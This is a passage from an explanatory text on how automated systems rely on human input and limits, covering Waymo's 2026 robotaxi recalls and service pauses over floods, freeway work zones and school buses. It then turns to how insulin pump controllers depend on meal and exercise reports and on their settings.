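Waymo did not have a software repair ready, so that same day its staff tightened the system's weather limits and revised its maps to exclude conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The staff's changes served as the interim remedy, and every affected car already had them. The final remedy was still in development in May, according to a letter from the regulator, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

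Waymo had also suspended service in San Antonio. It brought the cars back in stages, first driving them without customers, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). This let staff watch the cars in local conditions without putting passengers at risk, though other road users were still exposed.

The new limits failed in Atlanta a month later. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, and several cars got stuck in floodwater. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out, and that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring.

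Rachael Knudsen, who works for the newspaper, was in a Waymo that afternoon. Her usual 20-minute journey took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. It pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, she saw other cars moving easily through the left lane, but hers took the right lane, where the water was deeper. She said a customer service agent had to reverse the car out twice. Based on Waymo's account of its agents' role, the car may have been following a path that an agent suggested.

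Knudsen had the side information that the car needed at the bridge but no way to enter it. The weather limits could not supply it either, because they rely on forecasts and alerts for a whole district, and the depth of water in one lane depends on the slope of the road and the state of the drains. Even rainfall is hard to know street by street. Waymo (2022) pointed out when it introduced its own weather map that weather stations are typically at airports, and that one in Santa Clara county is on a mountain top above most of the clouds. Weather limits also cannot help when the water comes from another source, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to one.

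Waymo halted service in Atlanta after the storm. It also paused service in Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio's was already on hold, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. In Texas, the company acted on a forecast of severe weather, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

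Waymo resumed service in Atlanta after a week. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC (2026) that this was too soon, and that Waymo should have to prove it can handle ordinary road conditions, as people must to get a driving licence. Her profession gives her a reason to be critical, but the gap she identified is real, since Waymo said it aimed to resume "as soon as it's safe and reliable" and decided for itself when that was.

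### Two storms in San Francisco

Waymo had already stopped service because of an official warning. On 25 December 2025, it paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning early that morning and coordinated with city officials, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The following November, two storms hit the city within a week, and Waymo stopped too late for the first.

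Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of a manhole that was spouting water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a rider who had spent an hour and a half trying to cross the city. His car had pulled over about ten times at flooded streets, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support line. As in the power cut of December 2025, many cars had the same problem at once.

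Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Reducing the fleet was a half measure because it limited how many cars could be stranded but didn't help the remaining cars get through a flood.

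Service stayed off for the rest of the day. It must have resumed by the weekend, because on Sunday 22 November Waymo announced that it would stop again at 4 a.m. on Monday. Waymo cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air that brings heavy rain), king tides (the highest of the year) and public safety advisories. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that forecasters expected flooding at high tide from Monday until at least Thursday.

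Accounts differ slightly on whose decision this was. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) summarizes Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying that Waymo had "agreed" to pause, which suggests that the city raised the matter. Waymo said it was acting "proactively", and Lurie thanked the company for its decision. Neither account mentions an order.

Pausing early on the 23rd let Waymo take its cars off the roads before the bad weather arrived. On the 18th, passengers were already in the cars when the streets flooded, and suspending the service could not lift a stalled car out of the water. But pausing early also stopped the service for longer. Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County in late 2025, or over 33,000 a day. If half were in the Bay Area, each day of the pause cancelled more than 16,000 rides, some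 of them on streets that would have stayed dry.

Nobody can measure what the second pause prevented, because the cars were not in service. It is generally hard to judge people who stop a system in advance, because an unnecessary early pause produces no visible evidence of a mistake, whereas a late one results in videos of stranded cars.

The best time to pause service also depends on whose costs count. Suppose a day without service costs the company 1 unit. If it waits and the streets flood, it loses 0.5 units from half a day without service and spends 1.5 on recovering cars and compensating riders, for a total of 2. Pausing in advance is then cheaper for the company only when the chance of flooding is above 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

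Stranded cars also hold up ambulances, buses and other drivers. If that harm comes to 3 units, the total loss on a flooded day is 5, and a mayor who counts it will want the cars parked once the chance of flooding passes 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If riders also lose 1 unit from a day without service, the loss from pausing in advance rises to 2 and the loss on a flooded day to 5.5, which raises the threshold to 2 ÷ 5.5, or about 36%. The company would then be right to keep driving when the forecast is 30%, despite the mayor's objection. It would also keep driving at 45%, when it should pause the service.

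People also have to judge when to end a pause. According to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, Lurie said the second pause would go on indefinitely, so riders began the week of Thanksgiving with no date for the cars' return. Staff can learn from a forecast when the rain will stop, but somebody still has to check whether the streets have drained.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened freeways to public riders in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. Road agencies had scheduled these closures in advance, so someone knew about them before the cars set out. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's filings.

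On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Sometimes the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it had prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of the closed lanes. A list of planned closures would help with the first problem but might not help with the second, because the software could still prioritise another hazard.

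The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Riders could not take a freeway to San Francisco's airport over the holiday weekend (SFist, 2026). In June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

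Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, before every car had received the update. Its cars had not yet returned to Bay Area freeways on 30 July, when Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that they would be back within days.

In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the order will stand until Waymo shows the department that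 it has effectively corrected the problem.

Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything. The number of entries had also fallen, from seven in one day in May to three in the November incident, but judging whether the software update had reduced the rate would require the number of freeway miles behind each count. The DMV did not need to prove that the update was ineffective, because even an occasional entry is a serious risk when road workers are on foot behind a line of cones.

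The order applied only in California, but the fault could appear wherever the cars used freeways. Waymo had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and it voluntarily paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

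The two restrictions look the same to a rider, but different people decide when they end. Waymo can lift its own pause when its staff are satisfied, but in California it must satisfy the DMV, whose officials have seen two rounds of fixes followed by more entries. An outside check is more useful after a failed repair, because the failure shows the company's own tests missed something.

### The Austin school district's request

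In Texas, the people with local knowledge had no such power. After Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, but Waymo refused. Federal investigators had not yet opened their inquiry, which now includes the wrong answer a remote agent gave on 12 January 2026.

The cause of the earlier violations shows why a district might notice a problem before the company understands it. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. NHTSA's copy of the recall filing lists 12 citations linked to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. The district had cameras on its buses and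 knew when and where children would be crossing.

Waymo knew that its engineers had found the cause in October and had installed new software in every affected car by 17 November. When the Safety Board met in December, it also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. If the repair had worked, a daily stoppage would have deprived riders of trips for little benefit. But violations continued, so the repair had not fully worked, and under the threshold rule even modest doubt about it would have justified stopping the cars during the hours when a mistake could kill a child.

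The request also covered only a small part of the week. If buses ran for two hours each morning and two each afternoon, five days a week, the pause would have covered 20 of the week's 168 hours, or 12%. Those hours include the busiest times of day, so the pause would have cut rides by more than 12%.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, suggests that Waymo had alternatives to a full suspension. It could have put safety drivers in the cars or routed the cars away from school buses, whose positions are available through online tracking apps. Rerouting would have used the district's knowledge of where its buses were, and would have led to far fewer lost rides than a suspension. Koopman also asks whether people outside the company should help decide when to suspend service.

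### How wide the limits should be

Waymo says that its cars are safer than human drivers. If it is right, every suspension of service puts some people in more dangerous cars. One reader suggested to Koopman that the tradeoff may be worthwhile if driverless cars prevent many deaths overall but do worse in a few rare situations. Human drivers also do poorly in those situations. On the morning of the November flood, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in the water.

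Koopman replies to claims of this kind that good average figures can hide a bad record on one task. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars committed school bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The estimate rests partly on how many violations cameras and witnesses caught, but his point does not depend on an exact figure.

A low average crash rate can hide a high rate in rare conditions. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 onwards, according to the State Assembly. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 10,000, or 6,150 miles in total, was on a flooded street, and that the cars crash once per million miles on ordinary streets and 100 times per million on flooded ones. They would have about 61 crashes on ordinary streets and fewer than one on flooded streets, so their overall rate would still be about one per million miles. If human drivers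 crash four times per million miles overall, Waymo's cars would be four times as safe on average despite being very dangerous in floods.

The overall record is therefore not enough to decide whether the cars should drive through a flood, but it is a reason against a citywide suspension, which also stops them on dry streets. The more precisely staff can identify the dangerous streets and hours, the less of the safety benefit they give up. The loss also depends on what riders do instead. On 23 November the city was asking people to stay at home, so many people whose rides were cancelled may not have travelled at all. A commuter who can't get a robotaxi on an ordinary weekday will probably travel in a car with a human driver.

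Wide limits also depend on the car detecting when it has left the conditions it was designed for and responding safely. The incidents of 2026 show that either step can fail. The San Antonio car detected the flood but drove in, while some of the cars on the freeways never detected the construction zone. The car on Oak Street stopped, which kept it out of deeper water but blocked everyone else. Better sensors would not have prevented all of these failures, and until the software responds properly, keeping the cars out of such places is safer.

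Giving outsiders the power to stop the fleet is risky too. A school district loses nothing when a commuter can't get a ride, and a mayor may feel pressure to act after any widely shared video. Meehl's warning about people who find too many exceptions also applies to officials, who can't see whether the latest software has fixed a fault. Koopman proposes a rule that would depend less on anyone's judgment in the moment. It would work much like points on a driver's licence, with repeated violations forcing a company to suspend service or stop operating in the conditions where its cars commit them.

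One group could have the power to pause robotaxis and another the power to decide when they resume. A short stop causes little disruption, and the person who sees the need for it may be a fire chief or a school transport manager. Ending it safely requires evidence about the software, which the company holds, and an independent reviewer to examine that evidence if an earlier fix has failed. California now has one order that clears robotaxis from a few streets in two minutes and another that bars them from every freeway until the DMV is satisfied. Some dangers fall between these two cases, such as a king tide or the school run, which local officials can foresee and which last a few hours or days. San Francisco's mayor and Austin's school district could ask Waymo to stop for these, but Waymo agreed only to the mayor's request.

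## Insulin pumps: telling the controller about meals and exercise

Insulin pumps mostly rely on their wearers to remember to report information, unlike Waymo cars, which send a question when they need a fact from a person. A wearer may have to report several meals a day, as well as any exercise.

In type 1 diabetes the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. People with the condition take insulin for life, and the dose they need changes from hour to hour. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood much sooner. Too much insulin lowers glucose too far (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion or unconsciousness within minutes.

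### How a hybrid closed loop works

A hybrid closed loop is an insulin pump system that adjusts insulin automatically using a glucose sensor but still needs the wearer to report meals. It has become the standard of care for type 1 diabetes, according to Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025) in *Closed-loop therapy*. A sensor under the skin sends a reading every few minutes to a control algorithm on the pump or a phone. The algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and the pump delivers it under the skin.

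CamAPS FX, a phone app that uses an algorithm from the University of Cambridge, recalculates the insulin dose every 8 to 12 minutes. It aims for a glucose level of 5.8 mmol/L unless someone changes the target. Doctors usually judge such systems by time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL).

The systems do best overnight, when the user isn't eating or exercising. Meals are difficult because both the sensor and the insulin are slow. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood. Insulin from the pump has to seep into the blood from under the skin, so it usually takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. White bread raises blood glucose faster than that. If the controller waits until glucose is rising, most of its insulin will arrive late.

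The controller can't respond with a very large dose, because it can't take insulin back. If it gives too much, it can only stop giving more and sound an alarm so that the wearer eats some sugar. A person about to have lunch knows that food is coming, but a glucose sensor can't detect the meal until it starts to affect their glucose level.

### What a meal report does

In most systems, the wearer enters the grams of carbohydrate in a meal, and the system converts them into a dose using a ratio, which is one of the pump's settings. With a ratio of 1 unit per 10 g, a 60 g meal requires 6 units. The wearer takes this dose, called a bolus, before eating so that the insulin has time to start working.

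Suppose the wearer reports 90 g by mistake. The pump gives 9 units, which is 3 too many. If each unit lowers glucose by 2.8 mmol/L and the controller does not cut back, the extra insulin would lower it by 8.4 mmol/L. Someone who would otherwise have settled at 7 mmol/L would need sugar urgently, long before the insulin had its full effect.

In practice, the controller reduces insulin delivery. A pump that normally gives 1.5 units an hour can withhold 3 units by pausing for two hours. But the extra insulin already under the skin acts sooner than the withheld insulin would have, so glucose may still fall too low before the pause takes effect.

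If the wearer reports 30 g instead of 60 g, the dose is 3 units short and, without correction, glucose would rise 8.4 mmol/L too high. The controller can correct this error more easily than an over-report, because it can keep adding insulin but can only withhold insulin it has not yet delivered. Under-reporting therefore tends to cause a few hours of high glucose, while over-reporting can cause an emergency.

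Reporting a meal late can lead to too much insulin, just as exaggerating its carbohydrates can. Suppose the wearer remembers to report the meal 45 minutes into it, when the controller has already given 2 extra units in response to rising glucose. Entering the full 60 g then brings the total to 8 units, 2 too many, unless the pump's calculator subtracts the insulin already given.

### What a missed report costs

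To test this, Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues (2026), in *The CRUMB study*, asked 20 adolescents in Sicily to eat 12 breakfasts each at home, all with about 30 g of carbohydrate. Half were bread and jam, and half were bread and cured beef. The participants reported six of the breakfasts to their pumps and took a bolus for each, and let the algorithm handle the other six unreported.

Two hours after eating, glucose had risen by an average of 1.7 mmol/L when participants reported the meal and 4.0 mmol/L when they did not. (The paper's abstract reverses this result, but its text and tables both support it.) After four hours, glucose was back near its starting level either way. Over those four hours, participants spent about 39 fewer minutes in the target range when they did not report the meal. The researchers had calculated that 12 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting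 a two-hour difference of about 2.2 mmol/L, so 20 were more than enough to test for a difference of that size.

Reporting meals slightly increased the time spent with low glucose. Glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L for 2.5% of the time after reported breakfasts, or about six minutes, compared with 0.4% after unreported ones. When a meal is reported, the pump gives a set dose of insulin before anyone knows how the meal will affect glucose.

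The effect of an unreported meal also seemed to depend on the pump. After unreported meals, glucose rose by 3.1 mmol/L in users of the MiniMed 780G and 4.8 mmol/L in users of the Tandem t:slim X2. However, only ten participants used each system, they were not randomly assigned, and the two systems had different sensors.

A larger meal is harder for the controller to handle. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, Thabit, Lim and colleagues (2025) served adults in a Manchester hospital a 60 g meal without a bolus, to imitate a forgotten dose, while CamAPS FX controlled their insulin. With standard insulin, glucose was in range for only 19% of the four hours after the meal.

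The trial mainly tested whether a faster insulin would help. Each participant had two eight-hour sessions, one with ultra-rapid insulin and one with standard insulin. Among the 17 with usable data, average time in range over the whole session was 49.3% with the ultra-rapid insulin and 39.9% with the standard one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.9 points worse to 19.7 points better, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

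Thabit and colleagues planned for 19 people, which would have given a 90% chance of detecting an 8-point difference if the differences between each person's two sessions had a standard deviation of 10 points. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 20, so the trial had much less power than they intended. It also had no session with a normal bolus, so it can't show how much the missing report worsened glucose control. But even with the faster insulin, glucose was in range for only 23% of the four hours after the meal, which suggests that a faster insulin cannot yet replace reporting the meal.

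### How precise a report has to be

Counting carbohydrate is tedious, and many people do it badly. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery in youth*, Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024) tested whether a rough report of meal size could replace it. They enrolled 46 people aged 12 to 20 in Bern and Zurich, and 43 finished. Each used the CamAPS FX closed-loop system for two three-month periods, in random order. In one period they entered grams of carbohydrate, and in the other they tapped one of four icons for a snack or a small, medium or large meal.

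The researchers fitted the icons to each person's eating habits. A medium meal was the average meal in that person's three-day food record. A snack was a quarter of that size, a small meal was half, and a large meal was one and a half times.

Time in range was 69.9% with the icons and 70.7% with counting. After statistical adjustment, it was 0.6 points lower with the icons, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 points worse to 1.1 points better. Laesser and colleagues had decided in advance to call the icons non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out a loss of 5 points, or 72 minutes a day. They calculated that 42 participants would give them an 80% chance of showing this even if the icons truly lowered time in range by 3 points. The largest loss in the confidence interval, 2.4 points, was well inside the 5-point limit.

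One reason is that the participants' counting was rough. In a quiz with pictures of 16 dishes, their estimates were wrong by 23 g on average, and usually too low. Suppose a person's medium meal is 60 g and the four icons stand for 15, 30, 60 and 90 g. If she always picks the closest icon, she will be wrong by at most 15 g for any meal up to 105 g. Four well-chosen sizes can therefore be more accurate than an unreliable count in grams.

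The controller also made up for some of the errors. Its automatic delivery rose from 33.6 units a day with counting to 36.4 with icons, while boluses hardly changed. It could do this partly because participants tended to under-report, which leaves insulin for the controller to add.

Laesser and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may matter less than erratic ones. Someone who always reports 40 g of carbohydrate for a plate of pasta that contains 60 g will get the right dose if her doctor changes the ratio to 1 unit of insulin per 6.7 g. No ratio will suit someone who reports 40 g one day and 80 g the next for the same plate.

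Rough reports did less well in two other trials that Laesser and colleagues discuss. In Petrovski and colleagues' trial of 34 adolescents using the MiniMed 780G, time in range was 6.8 percentage points lower in the group that gave simplified reports than in the group that counted carbohydrates. The trial excluded anyone whose carbohydrate estimates were wrong by more than 20%, so the counting was much more accurate than in SMASH. The group with simplified reports also took fewer meal boluses (3.7 compared with 5.1), which may explain part of the difference.

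Haidar and colleagues gave 30 adults the same four size categories instead of fitting the categories to each person. Time in range was 70.5% with the categories and 74.1% with counting, and the results did not rule out a loss of 4 points, the trial's limit for an acceptable loss. Together, the three trials suggest that a rough report works when the sizes fit the person, the person's counting is mediocre and the algorithm adapts well. A person who counts accurately may do worse after switching.

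Some products already accept very rough reports. Users of the iLet, a pump sold in the United States, report only whether a breakfast, lunch or dinner has less carbohydrate than usual for them, the usual amount, or more. But rough reports may not feel like less work. Using the icons in SMASH took about as many taps as entering grams, and users were no more satisfied with them.

### How algorithms detect meals

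An algorithm could save the wearer more work by detecting meals automatically. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms that detect unreported meals or compensate for them. The simplest ones smooth out noise in the sensor readings, calculate how fast glucose is rising, and infer a meal when the rate stays above a threshold. Others use a mathematical model of the body to predict glucose from recent insulin doses. If the readings stay above the prediction, the wearer has most likely eaten. Machine-learning methods find patterns in past records, and some also use data on heart rate or movement.

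Across the studies that reported these figures, the median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were real. For someone who eats four times a day, that would mean about three missed meals and two false alarms a week. A false alarm is dangerous if the pump responds with a full meal dose, because there is no food to offset the insulin. Most of the systems dose cautiously, which keeps hypoglycaemia rare but leaves glucose higher after meals.

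Detecting a meal took about half an hour on average. In the CRUMB study, glucose peaked 86 minutes after an unreported breakfast. If the pump gives insulin at 30 minutes and the insulin takes another hour to reach full effect, it will do so just after the peak, too late to prevent it.

In one simulation, an algorithm that took 40 minutes to detect meals kept virtual patients' glucose in range 72% of the time, compared with 86% when they reported their meals. Some algorithms did better, including one that kept simulated patients in range 97% of the time without reports and 91% with them. However, 38 of the 69 studies used only simulated patients, whose meals and metabolism are more regular than real people's.

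In a trial in people, Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues tested an algorithm that detected meals after 26 minutes on average, with one false detection a day. In the four hours after unreported meals, it kept glucose in range 9 percentage points more of the time than a hybrid system did. This shows that detecting unreported meals helps, but not that it works as well as reporting them.

Other signals could shorten the delay. One experimental system recognised eating from wrist movements within 5 or 6 seconds. But a person can report a meal even earlier, when ordering it, and wrist movements give little information about how much carbohydrate the meal contains.

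### Trials without meal reports

Some people with diabetes and their families wrote their own software to automate insulin delivery rather than wait for manufacturers to do it. They published the code and connected the software to commercial pumps and sensors. Users generally set up these open-source systems themselves, and most versions have no regulatory clearance. One exception is Tidepool Loop, an algorithm from this community that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

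The open-source algorithm OpenAPS can run without meal reports. When glucose rises unexpectedly, it gives a series of small boluses and reduces the background insulin that would have followed. This delivers insulin earlier, and the algorithm doesn't need to estimate the size of the meal. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of AAPS, an Android app that uses the algorithm. One of the review's authors, Dana Lewis, works on OpenAPS, so she has an interest in the results.

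The first trial, Pancreas4ALL, took place at a residential camp with 16 adolescents. Each spent three days counting carbohydrate, three days giving rough reports and three days giving none, in random order. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions. The trial was designed to test whether the system was workable and safe, and was too small to show that the three approaches were equally good. Three days at a camp are also weak evidence of how the system would perform over a school term.

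CLOSE-IT was a longer test in adults aged 18 to 70. Participants used AAPS with meal reports for 12 weeks, then half stopped reporting meals and half continued reporting them for another 12 weeks. In preliminary results presented in 2025, time in range at the end was 66% without reports and 69% with them. After adjustment, time in range was 2.2 points lower without reports, or about half an hour a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

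CLOSE-IT was designed to test non-inferiority, and it met its criterion. The limit must have been wider than 6.2 points, or the confidence interval would have crossed it. CLOSE-IT would have failed under the 5-point limit that SMASH used. The trial is good evidence that stopping reports did not cause a large loss for these users, but the loss could still be big enough to matter to many doctors. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, who would have given the algorithm less to correct, so the test was harder.

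Manufacturers are now testing their own versions. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reported the first human trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm. The 24 adults in the trial spent three weeks reporting every meal, three weeks reporting none and three weeks reporting meals when they wished. Their glucose was in range 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7% of the time, respectively. In each period, it was below 3.0 mmol/L at most 0.3% of the time.

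Full reporting therefore increased time in range by 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day, and reporting at will achieved only about a third of that gain. The benefit was larger than in CLOSE-IT, perhaps because the Vivera participants were unusually good at managing their diabetes. They had been in range for about 83% of the time before the trial, and skilled users may lose the most when an algorithm lacks their information. The Vivera trial was a small feasibility study testing whether the algorithm was safe enough to study further, and the order of the three periods may have affected the results.

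As of January 2026, no manufacturer had clearance for use without meal reports, according to Lal and colleagues. In October, Isaacs (2026) wrote in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated systems still relied on reports of both meals and exercise. MiniMed began a larger trial of Vivera in 2026 to support approval. Its rival Tandem planned to apply to the FDA in 2027, and Insulet aimed to launch a system in 2028, according to MedTech Dive.

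People with type 2 diabetes, who often still make some insulin, may be able to do without reports sooner. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of CamAPS HX, which takes no meal reports, in 26 adults on dialysis. Time in range was 52.8% with the system and 37.7% with usual insulin treatment. The trial compared automation with manual dosing, so it does not show what meal reports would have added.

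### Reporting exercise

Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so a dose that is right for someone sitting at a desk can be too much for someone cycling. The wearer usually reports exercise by setting a higher glucose target for a few hours, and the controller then gives less insulin.

Suppose a woman sets off on her bicycle with 2 units of lunchtime insulin still to act. Normally they would lower her glucose by 5.6 mmol/L, and the food she is still digesting would raise it by the same amount. If cycling makes insulin 50% more effective, the 2 units will lower her glucose by 8.4 mmol/L, which is 2.8 more than the food will raise it. If she started at 6.5 mmol/L, she will drop to 3.7, below the target range. Pausing the pump when she sets off can't remove the insulin already in her body.

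If she had reported the ride before lunch, the pump could have given a smaller dose. With only 1 unit of insulin still to act, the extra fall in glucose would have been 1.4 mmol/L, and she would also have started the ride at a higher glucose level. Because insulin takes hours to wear off, an exercise report may have to come even earlier than a meal report.

A forgotten meal report leads to high glucose, which the controller can gradually correct, but a forgotten exercise report can lead to hypoglycaemia within the hour. A false exercise report, for example of a ride that rain then cancels, leaves glucose somewhat high for a while. If an unreported ride is ten times as harmful as a false report, the threshold rule from the robotaxi and weather examples implies she should report any ride with more than a 1 in 11 chance of happening.

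Lal and colleagues note that users of systems without meal reports can easily forget to report exercise, because they exercise less often than they eat. Some may also exercise less to avoid the extra task. Bainbridge's plant operators similarly lost the routine work that kept them ready for rarer and harder tasks.

SMASH, Pancreas4ALL, CLOSE-IT, CRUMB and the missed-bolus trial all varied or removed meal reports, so they don't measure the benefit of reporting exercise. In early work, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a system that combined glucose readings with measurements of energy use and sweating, and adjusted insulin for food and activity without meal or exercise reports. In tests on three people lasting 32 to 60 hours, glucose was in range 62% of the time and below range 1.6% of the time. With so few people and no comparison group, this shows only that the approach can work.

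In October 2026 a group led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D published a standard for fully closed-loop systems, which must work without requiring users to report meals or physical activity. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) notes that some current systems also require users to report sleep. It adds that the group accepts that some users may still want to take a bolus for meals.

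The standard ranks systems by the share of time glucose stays in a narrower range, 3.9 to 7.8 mmol/L. Its three classes require more than 50%, 70% and 90%. Isaacs equates 50% in this range to roughly 70% in the usual range. By that conversion, Vivera's 73.8% without meal reports would just reach the lowest class on glucose control. A system must also meet requirements on hypoglycaemia and users' quality of life.

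Only class 1a, a subdivision of the top class, includes an exercise test. Wearers do 30 minutes of moderate exercise, and their glucose must never fall below 3.0 mmol/L. They start with glucose in the narrower range and eat no carbohydrate for two hours beforehand, which limits the insulin still active. A system that passes could still have trouble when its wearer cycles back to work straight after lunch.

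## Insulin pumps: adjusting the settings and leaving automatic mode

A meal or exercise report affects a pump's dosing for the next few hours, but a setting affects every dose until somebody changes it, so a poor one can do harm for months. Wearers and their doctors therefore review the settings from time to time. Occasionally the wearer also has to switch the automation off.

### What each setting does

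People can usually adjust some combination of four settings, including the glucose target and the carbohydrate ratio. Lowering the target makes the controller give more insulin at the same sensor reading. Changing the ratio from 1 unit per 10 g to 1 unit per 8 g raises every meal dose by a quarter.

The correction factor is the amount by which 1 unit of insulin should lower glucose, so a smaller factor gives a larger correction. If the sensor reads 11.2 mmol/L and the target is 5.6, the pump calculates a correction of 2 units with a factor of 2.8 and 2.8 units with a factor of 2.0.

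Active insulin time is how many hours the pump counts a dose as still working. Suppose someone took 4 units 90 minutes ago, and the pump counts doses down evenly. If active insulin time is 3 hours, 2 of those units still count, but if it is 2 hours, only 1 does. When a high reading calls for 2.5 units, the pump subtracts the units that still count, so it gives 0.5 units in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Insulin really works for longer than 2 hours, so a doctor who chooses 2 hours is using the setting to control how forcefully the pump corrects high glucose rather than to record how long insulin works.

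According to *A Comparison of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, by Pemberton, Collins and colleagues, some systems update their own algorithms, but families and clinicians must retune Tandem's Control-IQ.

| System | What people can set | What the algorithm updates |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Target (5.6, 6.1 or 6.7 mmol/L), active insulin time (2 to 8 hours), carbohydrate ratio | Background insulin and correction factor, mostly from the last 5 to 7 days |
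| CamAPS FX | Target, carbohydrate ratio | Insulin sensitivity, active insulin time, daily pattern of need |
| Omnipod 5 | Target (6.1 mmol/L or higher), active insulin time, carbohydrate ratio, correction factor | Automatic delivery, from total daily insulin |
| Control-IQ | Background rates, carbohydrate ratio, correction factor | None of these settings |

For Control-IQ users, the correction factor may be the most useful setting to change. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* found that a stronger factor predicted more time in range with almost no extra hypoglycaemia. Stronger background rates and carbohydrate ratios were also associated with more time in range, but all these results come from records of users who had chosen their own settings.

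Some settings are temporary. The Omnipod 5's Activity feature, for example, raises the glucose target to 8.3 mmol/L for exercise. Wearers seldom use it. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, the median user had it on for 1% of the time, or less than two hours a week.

### Why settings go out of date

The amount of insulin a person needs changes with their body and habits. Infections and steroid drugs usually raise it, while losing weight or starting a physically active job tends to lower it. In pregnancy, doctors aim for lower glucose, and the need for insulin typically rises from the middle months onwards, then drops sharply after the birth. Children need more insulin as they grow, and puberty makes the body less sensitive to it.

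Insulin needs change especially fast after diagnosis, as the body loses its remaining ability to make insulin. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2025) followed 48 people who were aged 10 to 16 at diagnosis and used a Cambridge closed-loop algorithm for up to four years. Their average daily insulin rose from 27 units in the first three months to 54 units a year later, and to 66 by the end. Doubling in a year means growing by about 6% a month, so three months after a doctor changes the settings, the wearer needs about 19% more insulin.

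The algorithm increased its part of the dose much more than the wearers increased theirs. Background insulin, which the algorithm controls, rose from 11.8 to 40.9 units a day. The insulin that wearers gave themselves, mostly for meals, rose from 15.4 to 24.7 units. Time in range fell from 82% to 65%.

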